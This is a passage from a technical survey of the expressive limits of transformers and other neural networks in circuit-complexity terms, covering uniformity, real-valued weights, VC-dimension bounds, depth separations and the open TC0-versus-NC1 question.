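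London and Kanade use about log n coordinates to identify a position. Svete and colleagues need only two if precision can grow. To point to position t, they use the vector

(√(1/t), √(1 − 1/t))

which has length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is largest when they are equal, so attention can find the right position. For t = 4 the vector is (0.5, 0.866), and its dot product with the vector for t = 5 is 0.998, compared with 1 for an exact match. This gap shrinks roughly like 1/(8t³), so O(log n) bits are enough to detect it.

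Svete and colleagues distinguish these L-uniform families from fully uniform ones, in which one transformer with one rule for position vectors handles every length. They show that L-uniform families of padded log-precision transformers recognise exactly the languages in L-uniform TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that fully uniform padded transformers with average hard attention recognise exactly the languages in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. Using a family therefore gives an advantage here exactly if L-uniform TC0 differs from DLOGTIME-uniform TC0, which is an open question.

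The L-uniform families are no more powerful than DLOGTIME-uniform circuits if the transformer repeats a block of layers about log n times, or (log n)^d times for a larger constant d. Circuits of that depth can themselves carry out any computation that needs only logarithmic memory, including the one that generated the family.

The input length can also enter through softmax. To imitate average hard attention, Svete and colleagues multiply the scores by a factor that grows with n, a parameter that the generating machine may compute. They don't know whether a fully uniform softmax transformer needs this factor. They also leave open how much power transformers lose with position vectors that are simpler to compute. In their constructions with repeated layers, the vectors contain results of divisions that a constant-precision transformer could not compute from the position itself.

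### Recurrent networks with real weights

A single real weight can hold the advice for all input lengths. Siegelmann and Sontag proved this in the 1990s for recurrent networks, in which a fixed set of neurons updates its values repeatedly. The networks' activation function leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, and maps smaller numbers to 0 and larger ones to 1. In polynomial time, such networks decide exactly the languages in P if their weights are rational, and exactly those in P/poly if their weights can be any real numbers.

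To extract advice from a real weight, a network must read the weight's digits one at a time. One suitable encoding uses base 4, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The bits 101 become 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. If q is the current number, applying the activation function to 4q − 2 gives the first encoded bit b exactly, and 4q − 2b − 1 is the number that remains after removing the corresponding digit.

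| q | 4q − 2 | Bit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.859375 | 1.4375 | 1 | 0.4375 |
| 0.4375 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unused digits 0 and 2 leave gaps between the possible values of q, so a continuous function can read the bits without error. A weight with infinitely many digits can contain descriptions of C₁, C₂, C₃, …, one after the other. If the circuits have polynomial size, the network reaches the description of Cₙ after polynomially many steps and then evaluates the circuit.

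The reverse direction works because each step magnifies errors by at most a constant factor. A network that runs for T steps therefore gives the same answer if its weights are truncated to O(T) digits. An ordinary program can take those digits as an advice string. If the weights are rational, the program can contain them and needs no advice.

Maass's theorem gives a similar result at constant depth, where networks with arbitrary real weights decide exactly the languages in non-uniform TC0. Maass allows different weights for each input length, but Siegelmann and Sontag use one network for all lengths. A constant-depth network has too few layers to extract a long string of digits from a single weight, but it can compare the weight with another number.

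### A transformer that contains the halting probability

Dooley and colleagues construct an uncomputable transformer from such a comparison. Their constant is Chaitin's halting probability, Ω. Take a universal Turing machine for which no halting program is the beginning of another, and let coin flips determine its program bit by bit. The probability that it halts is

Ω = Σ 2^(−|x|), where x runs over all programs that halt and |x| is the length of x.

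A three-bit halting program contributes 1/8 to Ω. The language contains exactly the bit strings whose fraction of ones is less than Ω.

The transformer has one layer and needs no position vectors. Its attention head weights all positions equally and outputs s/n, where s is the number of ones. The feedforward network computes

max(0, Ω − s/n)

and the transformer accepts if the result is positive. If Ω were 0.7182…, the transformer would accept strings of 10 bits with at most 7 ones, and strings of 1,000 bits with at most 718.

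A program that decided this language could compute Ω by binary search, testing a string in which half the bits are ones, then one with a quarter or three quarters, and so on. The first k binary digits of Ω would be enough to solve the halting problem for all programs of at most k bits. One could run all programs in parallel until those that had halted contributed at least the value of these digits to Ω. Any program of at most k bits still running would never halt, because halting would add at least 2^(−k) and push the total above Ω. Since the halting problem is undecidable, so is this language.

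The language is still computably enumerable, because running more and more programs gives lower bounds that approach Ω. An algorithm can use these bounds to eventually confirm that s/n is less than Ω, but not that it is greater.

For each n, one threshold gate can test whether s is less than nΩ, so the language is in non-uniform TC0. The necessary advice is the largest acceptable value of s, which takes about log₂ n bits. The real constant Ω supplies these bits for every n in a single fixed transformer.

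This limits Chiang's bound on exact softmax transformers, which places them in uniform TC0 if their outputs stay at least 2^(−n^k) away from the threshold. Suppose the transformer outputs Ω − s/n without applying the ReLU. Because Ω is algorithmically random, its distance from every fraction s/n is at least c/n³ for some constant c > 0. This margin is much larger than Chiang requires, yet the language is undecidable. So the bound can hold only for weights whose digits uniform circuits can compute, such as rational weights. For arbitrary real weights, the same argument gives non-uniform TC0.

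Rounding to log precision doesn't remove the problem either. If a transformer stores Ω to 4 log₂ n binary digits, the error is at most 1/n⁴, which is smaller than c/n³ for large n. The stored number contains more digits of Ω as n grows. The memory condition in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem excludes this because no machine can compute those digits.

Trained networks do not have such weights. A number in the usual 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits regardless of the input length, so it cannot supply new advice for longer inputs. The uniform bound is therefore the appropriate one for a single trained transformer whose position vectors follow a simple formula.

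### Uniform circuits over the reals

Arithmetic circuits need a separate definition of uniformity because an ordinary Turing machine cannot print an arbitrary real number. Barlag and colleagues call a circuit family uniform if an algorithm outputs the circuit Cₙ when given n, and refer to the theory of Blum–Shub–Smale machines. Such a machine's program may contain only finitely many real constants, and the machine must compute every other number in Cₙ from these by arithmetic.

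The time limit affects which constants the circuits can contain. In polynomial time, repeated squaring can still produce constants as large as 2^(2ⁿ). With only c · log₂ n steps, it gives at most 2^(n^c), which has polynomially many digits.

Uniformity in this sense does not guarantee that a program can decide the resulting languages on bit strings. Let r be a real number whose n-th binary digit is 1 if the n-th Turing machine halts and 0 otherwise. A machine with the constant r can find this digit by doubling and comparing about n times, then store it in Cₙ. The set of strings 1ⁿ for which the n-th Turing machine halts therefore has a uniform family over the reals, although it is undecidable. A stricter time limit does not rule out undecidable languages, since the test nΩ − s > 0 uses the same constant Ω in every circuit. To exclude them, the definition must also restrict the machine's own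 constants, for instance to rational numbers.

The correspondence between graph neural networks and arithmetic circuits preserves uniformity in both directions. In their proofs, Barlag and colleagues explicitly construct each from the other, so an algorithm that generates the networks for all graph sizes can be converted into one that generates the circuits, and vice versa. This holds even when each network contains a lookup table for one particular circuit, because an algorithm that prints the circuit can also print the table.

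Barlag and colleagues leave open how strict this notion should be. DLOGTIME-uniformity is the standard for Boolean circuits, and they ask what its precise counterpart for graph neural networks would be. A definition would have to specify which questions about a network the algorithm must answer quickly, given that every layer contains a separate circuit for each possible number of neighbours. Grohe's uniform TC0 bound needs no such definition because it concerns a single network for graphs of all sizes.

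## Limits on networks that compute with unlimited precision

A network of fixed size cannot compute every function, even with exact real numbers, although a single real constant lets a transformer recognise an undecidable language. A real number can hold infinitely many digits, but the network must extract them with a limited number of operations, and theorems from real geometry limit how many digits it can use.

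### Packing a string into one number

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, prove that a one-layer transformer with average hard attention and rational numbers can recognise every set of bit strings. Let pᵢ be the i-th prime. Position i holds the number 1/pᵢ if its bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. An attention head that weights all positions equally outputs the average of these numbers, and multiplying by n gives their sum. For the string 1011 the sum is

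1/2 + 0 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 59/70

The denominator is 70 = 2 × 5 × 7, so the ones are at positions 1, 3 and 4. One number therefore encodes the whole string. The numbers at the individual positions are short, because pᵢ is only about i ln i, so 1/pᵢ takes O(log i) bits.

The attention head only packs the string, so the feedforward part must decide whether the string belongs to the language. The theorem assumes that the feedforward part can compute any function whose output is at most a constant factor longer than its input. A yes-or-no answer is a single bit, so this includes the function that decides the language, whatever the language is.

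Merrill and colleagues call this construction unrealistic and note that practical feedforward networks with fixed weights cannot compute every computable function. They then require all denominators to be powers of 2. With this restriction, packing the string takes numbers such as 2^(−i), which need about i bits instead of log i, and the transformer can recognise only languages in TC0.

The feedforward parts of practical networks often use ReLU activations, which limit what they can compute from a string packed into a single number. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) shows that a ReLU network with l layers of m neurons and a single number as input computes a piecewise linear function with at most (2m)^l pieces. Each piece crosses the threshold for acceptance at most once, so a network with two layers of 100 neurons can switch between accepting and rejecting at most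 40,000 times as its input increases. The strings of 16 bits give 65,536 different packed numbers. A language that contains every second one in order of size requires 65,535 switches, so this network cannot decide it, however precise its weights are.

### The VC dimension of a softmax transformer

Dooley and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every way of encoding the string. It applies to transformers with softmax attention, ReLU feedforward networks, exact real arithmetic, and a fixed number of layers, heads and parameters. On inputs of length n, such an architecture has VC dimension O(n⁴), meaning that the largest set of inputs it can label in every possible way, as its weights vary over all real numbers, has size O(n⁴). Computing every function of n bits would require a VC dimension of 2ⁿ, so no such architecture can do this when n is large. The theorem of Merrill and colleagues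 remains true for their model, but its conclusion fails when the feedforward part is a ReLU network of fixed size.

The proof starts from a general theorem by Karpinski and Macintyre. Whether the network accepts each of V inputs depends on the signs of certain functions of the weights. The surfaces where these functions are zero divide the space of all possible weights into regions. The labels of the V inputs can change only at a surface, so a small number of regions allows only a small number of labellings.

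With a single weight, the surfaces are points on a line. If each input contributes at most B points, V inputs divide the line into at most 2VB + 1 points and intervals. Labelling the inputs in all 2^V ways therefore requires 2^V ≤ 2VB + 1. For B = 1,000, V can be at most 14. The VC dimension grows at most about as fast as log B.

With k weights, the theorem considers up to k equations at once. Let B be a bound on the number of connected components of their common solution set, meaning the separate pieces it consists of, whenever this set is smooth and has the expected dimension. The VC dimension is then at most

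2 log₂ B + (16 + 2 log₂ s)k

where s is the number of different functions in the condition for acceptance.

For a sine neuron, no finite bound B exists, because sin(wx) = 0 has infinitely many solutions w. Exponentials don't oscillate, and a sum of m of them with different rates, such as 3eʸ − 5e²ʸ + e⁴ʸ, is zero for at most m − 1 values of y. Khovanskii proved a similar bound for systems of equations in many variables. If the equations are polynomials in the variables and in q exponentials of linear expressions, then log B is O(q² + M log M), where M is the largest of the number of variables, the number of equations and the degree.

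Dooley and colleagues rewrite the transformer to fit this theorem. ReLU has a corner at zero, which violates the smoothness condition, so they treat each pattern of active and inactive neurons separately. With L layers and vectors of length d, there are 2^(Lnd) patterns. This makes s enormous, but the bound depends only on log s, which is O(n).

Softmax is harder to handle, because the exponentials in one layer contain fractions of exponentials from the layer before. Dooley and colleagues introduce a new variable for each attention score sᵢⱼ and each attention weight αᵢⱼ. One equation defines the score as a product of query and key, and another defines the weight:

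αᵢⱼ · (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)) = exp(sᵢⱼ)

This removes the division and leaves a single variable in each exponent. In layer normalisation, u² can replace the square root of v, where u is a variable satisfying u⁴ = v.

Each head has one exponential for every pair of positions, so L layers with H heads each have LHn² exponentials. The system may describe the network's computation on up to k different inputs, so the total number of exponentials, q, is at most kLHn². Since k, L and H don't depend on n, q is O(n²) and q² is O(n⁴). There are also O(n²) new variables and equations, which add only a term of order n² log n.

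Hard attention uses no exponentials, and its VC dimension is much smaller than that of softmax attention. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove that a hard-attention transformer with L layers, W weights and no layer normalisation has VC dimension O(LW log(nW)), where n is the number of input positions. Once the ranking of the attention scores and the pattern of active neurons are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights. Each head compares about n² pairs of scores for each position, but the number of comparisons affects the bound only through its logarithm.

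The factor log n is necessary because an input can list all possible strings of about log₂ n labels, and the transformer can select a whole string by attending to one position. The upper bound of Yang and colleagues covers average hard attention, the kind used in the string-packing argument. A transformer with this kind of attention and fixed-size ReLU networks as its feedforward parts has a VC dimension that grows like log n instead of 2ⁿ.

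### Symmetric functions on six symbols

A symmetric function depends only on how often each symbol occurs in the input. Over an alphabet of two symbols, there are n + 1 possible combinations of counts. Over six symbols there are

(n + 5)(n + 4)(n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/120

which grows like n⁵. A symmetric function can assign any answer to each combination, so this number is also the VC dimension of the family of all symmetric functions. Since n⁵ eventually exceeds any constant times n⁴, every fixed softmax architecture fails to compute some symmetric functions on six symbols once n is large enough.

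Non-uniform TC0 contains all of these functions, because a threshold circuit can count each symbol and look up the answer in a table with about n⁵/120 rows. A softmax transformer of fixed size therefore cannot recognize some languages in non-uniform TC0, even with exact real numbers. The proof does not assume any unproved separation between complexity classes. The circuits can store more answers as n grows, while the transformer has the same number of parameters at every length.

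Dooley and colleagues add that the result still holds if the weights and position vectors change with n in an uncomputable way. This is true if all functions on inputs of a given length share the same position vectors. If each function can have its own, the position vectors add a number of parameters proportional to n, but the proof relies on k being constant. With k proportional to n, the same count gives q = O(n³) and a VC dimension of O(n⁶). The argument then works with eight symbols, whose symmetric functions have a VC dimension of order n⁷, but not with six.

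The theorem also has little bearing on inputs of realistic length, because the constant in front of n⁴ is about (kLH)². For a transformer with a million parameters and 100 heads in total, the constant is about 10¹⁶. The number of combinations exceeds 10¹⁶ · n⁴ only when the input has more than about 10¹⁸ symbols.

The counting argument also does not identify a particular function that the networks cannot compute. Finding an explicit one over a fixed alphabet may be very difficult. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) show in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that strong enough lower bounds for transformer encoders would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Their construction turns a circuit of depth L into a transformer of depth 6L if each gate's output depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. For general circuits of this kind with depth 3 or more, nobody has proved that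 an explicit function needs more than linearly many wires.

### Reading the digits of a number

Explicit tasks that transformers cannot solve are easier to find when the inputs are real numbers. Suppose the input contains a number x between 0 and 1 and an index b, and the transformer must output the b-th binary digit of x. If we treat x as a parameter, the VC dimension is at least ℓ, because the first ℓ digits of x can be chosen freely and the indices 1, …, ℓ can therefore receive every possible labelling. If x occupies a single position, the upper bound on the VC dimension is again O(n⁴), so no transformer can solve the task for all indices up to ℓ if ℓ grows faster than n⁴.

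A transformer cannot compute such distant digits even if, for each n, it only has to output the b-th digit for one fixed b. The b-th digit of x is 1 on 2^(b−1) separate intervals. The third digit, for example, is 1 on four intervals, which begin at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Dooley and colleagues use Khovanskii's theorem to show that if all other inputs are fixed, the values of x that a transformer accepts form at most 2^(O(n⁴)) intervals. A transformer can therefore output the b-th digit only if b is O(n⁴).

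This is compatible with the transformer that contains the halting probability Ω, because only O(log n) digits of Ω affect its answers.

### Split VC dimension and one-layer transformers

The VC dimension describes a family of functions, but a trained network computes only one. In *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) adapt the concept to a single function by dividing the input positions into two groups and treating the symbols in one group as parameters. This gives a family of functions of the remaining symbols. The split VC dimension is the largest VC dimension that any such division gives.

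For example, the function (x₁ AND x₂) XOR (x₃ AND x₄), where XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1, has split VC dimension 2. Let x₂ and x₄ be the parameters and x₁ and x₃ the input bits. If x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, the function equals x₂, and if x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, it equals x₄. The parameters can therefore label these two inputs in all four ways. Labelling three inputs in all eight ways would take at least three parameter bits, which would leave one input bit and only two possible inputs, so the dimension cannot be higher than 2.

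Dooley and colleagues prove that a trained softmax transformer has split VC dimension O(n⁶), because up to n input vectors can now serve as parameters. This bound does not rule out any language over a finite alphabet. With c symbols in the alphabet, the parameters have at most cⁿ possible settings, so they produce at most cⁿ labellings. Every language therefore has split VC dimension at most n log₂ c at length n, far below n⁶. The digit task avoids this problem because a real number has infinitely many possible values.

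For a single layer, the method gives much stronger limits. Suppose the input is an index i, then n bits, then a blank token at which the transformer must output the i-th bit. At the blank token, an attention head returns

(α(i) + β(bits)) / (γ(i) + ρ(bits))

where α and β are vectors of length d, and γ and ρ are numbers. The n bits affect this result only through the d + 1 real numbers in β and ρ. If these are the parameters, the VC dimension is at most polynomial in d, the number of heads and the size of the final feedforward network. But the n possible values of i can receive every labelling, so at least one of these three quantities must grow at least like a fixed power of n. In later layers, the vectors already mix information about the index and the bits, so the sums no longer separate in this way.

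Kozachinskiy (2024) introduced this technique in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*. Earlier proofs used communication complexity and required numbers with few bits. The 2024 note applies the technique to composing functions and to finding two numbers in a list that add up to zero. The 2025 paper adds a task about triples of numbers and one about composing two relations, such as determining whether two researchers have a common co-author. The last task uses a finite alphabet, since each input token contains two bits.

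Kozachinskiy explains that the condition on the feedforward network is necessary. An attention head with unlimited precision can pack the whole input into one number, and a large enough feedforward network can unpack that number and compute any function. This string-packing argument therefore holds if the feedforward network can grow with n.

Exact numbers do help with some tasks. To recognise palindromes, one attention layer can compute a number proportional to

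(x₁ − xₙ) + (x₂ − xₙ₋₁)/10 + (x₃ − xₙ₋₂)/100 + …

with one term for each pair of opposite bits. This number is 0 exactly when the string is a palindrome, so a feedforward network of constant size can finish the task. If the number of bits of precision grows more slowly than every power of n, the vectors must have at least n^c coordinates for some c > 0. Here the network needs only to compare the packed number with zero, without extracting its digits.

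Chen and colleagues proved limits on multi-layer masked softmax transformers, but their proof requires limited precision. In *Indexing*, Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) prove multi-layer limits with exact real numbers for recurrent networks, for state-space models such as Mamba, which update their memory linearly, and for masked transformers with linear attention, which replaces the exponential with a simpler function. If the index comes after the bits, each layer of these models has already compressed the bits into a small set of real numbers before the index arrives. A constant number of layers then cannot retrieve the right bit unless layer size grows at least as fast as some power of n.

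A softmax transformer of constant size can retrieve the bit at a given index in one layer if the index comes last, because the last position can use the index as a query and attend directly to that bit. If the index comes first and the answer must be output at a blank final token, a small softmax transformer needs two layers, while a recurrent network needs only one.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also trained small models on both versions of the task. With 64 bits, 38 of 40 runs succeeded for configurations that have a known small solution, and none of 75 succeeded for configurations that the theorems rule out at large n. With 8 bits, 70 of 75 runs succeeded for those same ruled-out configurations. These results fit the theory, but the failures alone are weak evidence, since training can also fail when suitable weights exist.

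### Depth and real inputs

The VC bounds treat the number of layers as a constant. A depth separation instead compares deep networks with shallow ones, and the earliest such results for ReLU networks of many layers concern real inputs. The tent function

t(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it k times gives a sawtooth with 2^k linear pieces, because each application doubles their number. For k = 30, the bound of (2m)^l pieces means that a network with two layers needs at least 16,384 neurons per layer, while a network with 30 layers needs two per layer.

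Telgarsky (2016) extends this idea in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* to shallow networks that only have to approximate the function. For every k, some constant-width networks with about k³ layers compute functions that networks with O(k) layers can approximate only if they have at least on the order of 2^k neurons. The result covers ReLU and every other piecewise polynomial activation function.

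The sawtooth has slope 2^k, so two inputs only 2^(−k) apart can have outputs 0 and 1. Rounding the inputs to fewer than k binary digits removes most of these oscillations. Telgarsky's separation therefore needs very precise inputs.

### A product of n constants

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* gives a depth separation for bits by requiring an exact real output. For each i, choose two nonnegative constants θᵢ(0) and θᵢ(1). The input bits determine which constants to multiply:

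P(x) = θ₁(x₁) · θ₂(x₂) ⋯ θₙ(xₙ)

Setting θᵢ(0) to 1 and θᵢ(1) to the square root of the i-th prime gives the square root of the product of the selected primes.

A deep ReLU network can multiply the constants one at a time. If a is the product so far, x is the next bit, and M is at least as large as any product that can occur, the next product is

ReLU(aθ(0) − Mx) + ReLU(aθ(1) − M(1 − x))

The term with M makes the neuron for the wrong constant output 0. For example, if a = √2, θ(0) = 1, θ(1) = √3, M = 3 and x = 1, the neurons output ReLU(√2 − 3) = 0 and ReLU(√6) = √6. The network has n + 1 layers of constant width.

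A shallow network must be wide because its output is a sum of products of weights, one for each unblocked path. The input determines which paths are unblocked but doesn't change their products.

With two bits and the primes 2 and 3, the four outputs are 1, √2, √3 and √6, which are linearly independent over the rationals. If the network had only three paths, all four outputs would be sums of the same three numbers, so they could not be independent. The network therefore has at least four paths.

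A network needs at least 2ⁿ paths for n bits, but one of width w and depth d has only O(w^d), whatever its weights. For 60 bits and depth 3, the width must therefore be at least 2²⁰, or about a million, ignoring constant factors. If the width is polynomial in n, the depth must be at least on the order of n/log n.

An arithmetic circuit needs only one multiplication gate. Each factor is an affine function of its bit,

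θᵢ(xᵢ) = θᵢ(0) + (θᵢ(1) − θᵢ(0))xᵢ

so the circuit computes the n factors in parallel and multiplies them all at once. The function is therefore in FAC0 over the reals.

Constant-depth circuits whose multiplication gates have only two inputs need exponential size to compute the function, even with sign and ReLU gates. On bit inputs, every gate's value is a sum of products of the circuit's constants, with integer coefficients. Each level of binary multiplication at most squares the number of different products available, so a circuit of size s and depth d has at most (s + 1)^(2^d) of them. The function requires 2ⁿ different products, so s must be exponential in n when d is constant. The function is therefore outside FSAC0 with sign gates, which contains every function that average hard attention transformers compute.

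The choice of activation function matters just as much. If the constants are positive, a single neuron with the exponential as its activation function computes

P(x) = exp(ln θ₁(x₁) + … + ln θₙ(xₙ))

because the exponent is an affine function of the bits. Threshold circuits can find the leading digits of P(x) with the same formula, by adding stored logarithms and evaluating a power series for the exponential. The lower bound depends on exact outputs, but exactness is also what makes an unconditional proof possible, since a similar separation for yes-or-no outputs would solve a major open problem about threshold circuits.

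### Hardware that rounds

Real hardware rounds its numbers, and the theorems of Dooley and colleagues don't include rounding among the permitted operations. In principle, rounding could be powerful. If ⌊z⌋ is z rounded down to a whole number, the b-th binary digit of x is

⌊2^b · x⌋ − 2⌊2^(b−1) · x⌋

so two exact rounding operations can extract a digit that lies beyond the reach of a softmax transformer.

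Dooley and colleagues reply that engineers routinely train language models at high precision and then quantise them (store their numbers in fewer bits) without a catastrophic loss of accuracy. If the models relied on rounding to extract distant digits, quantisation should destroy this ability. This is reasonable evidence about trained models, but it doesn't show what a transformer with specially chosen weights could do.

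For actual machines, counting gives a more direct answer. A transformer with k parameters of p bits each has at most 2^(kp) parameter settings. With given position vectors, it can therefore compute at most 2^(kp) functions at each input length, so its VC dimension is at most kp, however the machine rounds. For a million 16-bit parameters, this bound is 16 million. The symmetric functions on six symbols already have a VC dimension of more than 17 million at length 70, so the transformer cannot compute some of them at that length, whatever its parameter values. The theorem for exact real numbers gives this result only at a length of about 10¹⁸. To compute all of these functions at every length n with a fixed number of parameters, the machine would need the number of bits per parameter to grow at least in proportion to n⁵.

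## What a TC0 bound rules out, and on what assumptions

Placing a network in TC0 does not rule out most ordinary arithmetic, because constant-depth threshold circuits can do it. They can count, add, multiply and divide, and they can multiply together a long list of numbers. They can also sort, and a longer list requires more gates but the same depth. To sort 7, 3 and 9, a circuit compares all pairs at once and counts, for each number, how many of the others are smaller. The counts are 1, 0 and 2, so the sorted order is 3, 7, 9.

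Division is in TC0, even though long division works one digit at a time, with each step depending on the result of the previous one. Such dependence makes a problem seem to lie outside TC0, but this impression can mislead, so theorists rely on complete problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can easily be translated into it.

### Permutations of five objects

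The word problem can be pictured with five cups in a row and a list of permutations, each of which is an instruction for moving the cups between the five places. The task is to decide whether following the whole list returns every cup to its starting place. The list can have any length n, but there are always five cups.

For example, let σ move the cups from places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to places 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1. Let τ move them to places 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The inverses σ⁻¹ and τ⁻¹ undo these moves. Applying σ, τ, σ⁻¹ and τ⁻¹ in that order has the following effect.

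| Starting place | After σ | After τ | After σ⁻¹ | After τ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

No cup returns to its place, so the answer is no. The net effect is a single loop through all five places, 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1.

Barrington proved in the 1980s that this word problem is complete for NC1. It belongs to NC1 because a circuit can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, halving the list each round. After about log₂ n rounds a single permutation remains, and each combination needs only a small circuit of fixed size.

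The harder half of Barrington's theorem turns any NC1 circuit into a list of permutations. To compute the AND of two bits x and y, take the list σ, τ, σ⁻¹, τ⁻¹, where σ and τ do not commute. The permutations σ and σ⁻¹ are applied only if x is 1, and τ and τ⁻¹ only if y is 1. If x is 1 and y is 0, for example, only σ and σ⁻¹ remain, and they cancel. The list therefore leaves every element in place unless both bits are 1.

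For a larger circuit, each of the four permutations is replaced by a list of permutations that computes an earlier gate. Relabelling the places turns any loop through all five places into any other, so the result of one gate can always serve as σ or τ in the next. Adding one fixed permutation to the end of a list computes NOT, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of gates makes the list at most about four times as long, so a circuit of depth 2 log₂ n gives a list of about n⁴ permutations, each of which depends on a single input bit.

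If TC0 circuits could solve the word problem, they could solve every problem in NC1 by the same translation. So unless TC0 equals NC1, a network that can recognize only languages in TC0 fails on the word problem at some input lengths.

The theorem needs five objects. If all the permutations are rotations of the row, their order doesn't matter, and a threshold circuit can add up the shifts. With up to four objects, a fixed number of such counting stages is enough for any list of permutations, so the problem is in TC0. With five, this method fails because the permutations form a non-solvable group.

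### Connectivity and circuit evaluation

A graph can represent a list of permutations. The graph for the example has five columns of five vertices, one column for the start and one for each step, and edges join each place to the place where the next permutation moves its cup. The edges form five separate paths, and the path from place 1 on the left ends at place 3 on the right. A network that can decide whether two vertices are connected can therefore solve the word problem by checking five pairs of vertices. If TC0 differs from NC1, connectivity is outside TC0 too.

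A weaker assumption is enough for connectivity. Under suitable uniformity conditions, the classes form the chain

TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

where NL extends L, the class for programs with logarithmic memory, to programs that may also guess.

| Problem | Complete for | A uniform TC0 network fails unless |
|---|---|---|
| Word problem for five objects | NC1 | TC0 = NC1 |
| Are two vertices of an undirected graph connected? | L | TC0 = L |
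| Does a directed graph have a path from s to t? | NL | TC0 = NL |
| What does a given circuit output on a given input? | P | TC0 = P |

The limit in the last row is the safest because its assumption, TC0 ≠ P, follows from any of the other three separations. If TC0 equalled P, every class in between would also equal TC0. Some transformers can evaluate circuits given as input, but this does not contradict the limit, because each such transformer handles circuits only up to some fixed depth and the P-complete problem includes circuits of every depth.

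Limits on networks with arbitrary real weights require the assumption that non-uniform TC0 differs from non-uniform NC1, because the known bounds place these networks only in non-uniform TC0. This assumption is stronger than its uniform counterpart. If uniform TC0 equals uniform NC1, a uniform TC0 circuit family solves the word problem, so the non-uniform classes are equal too. The converse might fail, because advice might let TC0 circuits solve the word problem even if no uniform family can.

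### The state of the separations in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no proof of any of these separations was known. The January 2026 paper *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* calls the separation of constant from logarithmic depth widely believed but unproved, and names composition in non-solvable groups as a candidate for proving it. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October. They include a proof that randomness adds no power to logarithmic-memory computation, but no separation of TC0 from NC1. The November proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns arithmetic circuits and does not carry over to these separations.

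Experts disagree about how soon a proof of P ≠ NP will come. Fortnow did not expect to see one in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026), while Aaronson thought one might soon follow VP ≠ VNP (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the limits on networks, because TC0 could still equal P.

The closest recent advance for Boolean circuits is a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all entries in a list are different. An OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication from 24 November implies that solving this problem with circuits of two-input gates takes at least on the order of N(log N)^η gates, where N is the number of input bits and η is a positive constant. Earlier bounds for explicit problems were only linear. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element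 distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes a computer-checked derivation of the circuit bound and a circuit for the problem with at most 4N² gates. Element distinctness is in AC0 because a circuit can compare all pairs at once, so the bound does not separate any of the classes.

A bound not much larger would be enough if it applied to the word problem. If constant-depth threshold circuits could solve this problem with n³ wires, a list of a million permutations would take 10¹⁸ wires. A circuit could instead split the list into 100,000 groups of ten and find the combined effect of each group with about 10³ wires. This takes 10⁸ wires and leaves 100,000 permutations. Five more rounds finish the task with about 1.1 × 10⁸ wires in total, ignoring constant factors, at six times the original depth.

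Smaller groups bring the number of wires closer to n but increase the constant depth. Allender and Koucký used this idea to show that TC0 ≠ NC1 would follow if the word problem were proved to need at least n^1.01 wires at every constant depth. The known bounds on threshold circuits for parity have a similar form, but their exponent falls towards 1 as the depth grows.

### Natural proofs

In the 1990s, Razborov and Rudich gave a reason why the methods that work against AC0 fail against TC0. The argument that parity is outside AC0 relies on whether a function is "stubborn", meaning that it never becomes constant while at least √n of its n inputs remain free, however the others are fixed. Parity is stubborn, but no function in AC0 is once n is large, because some way of fixing its inputs makes it constant while at least √n remain free.

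Almost all Boolean functions are stubborn, and an algorithm can test for stubbornness fairly quickly given the function's full truth table. Each of the n inputs is either free, fixed at 0 or fixed at 1, so there are at most 3ⁿ cases to check. For 20 inputs this is about 3.5 billion cases, while the truth table has about a million rows.

Razborov and Rudich call a lower-bound proof natural if it uses a property with these three features:

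- no function in the circuit class has the property;
- a noticeable share of all functions have it;
- an algorithm can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the truth table.

An attacker could use such a property to break any pseudorandom functions in the class. A secret key selects a pseudorandom function from a family, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a completely random function. The attacker would write out the function's truth table and test it for the property. A random function would pass with noticeable probability, but a function in the class never would.

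TC0 appears to contain pseudorandom functions. Naor and Reingold's construction uses a prime p, a number g and secret numbers a₁, …, aₙ. The input bits select some of the secret numbers, and the function raises g to the power of their product, modulo p. Real keys use enormous primes, but a small example has p = 23, g = 2 and secret numbers 3, 5 and 4. The input 101 then gives 2^(3·4) mod 23 = 2, and the input 111 gives 2^(3·5·4) mod 23 = 9.

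Iterated multiplication is in TC0, so a threshold circuit can compute the product of the selected numbers. It can then compute the power with a second iterated multiplication, of stored values of g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on.

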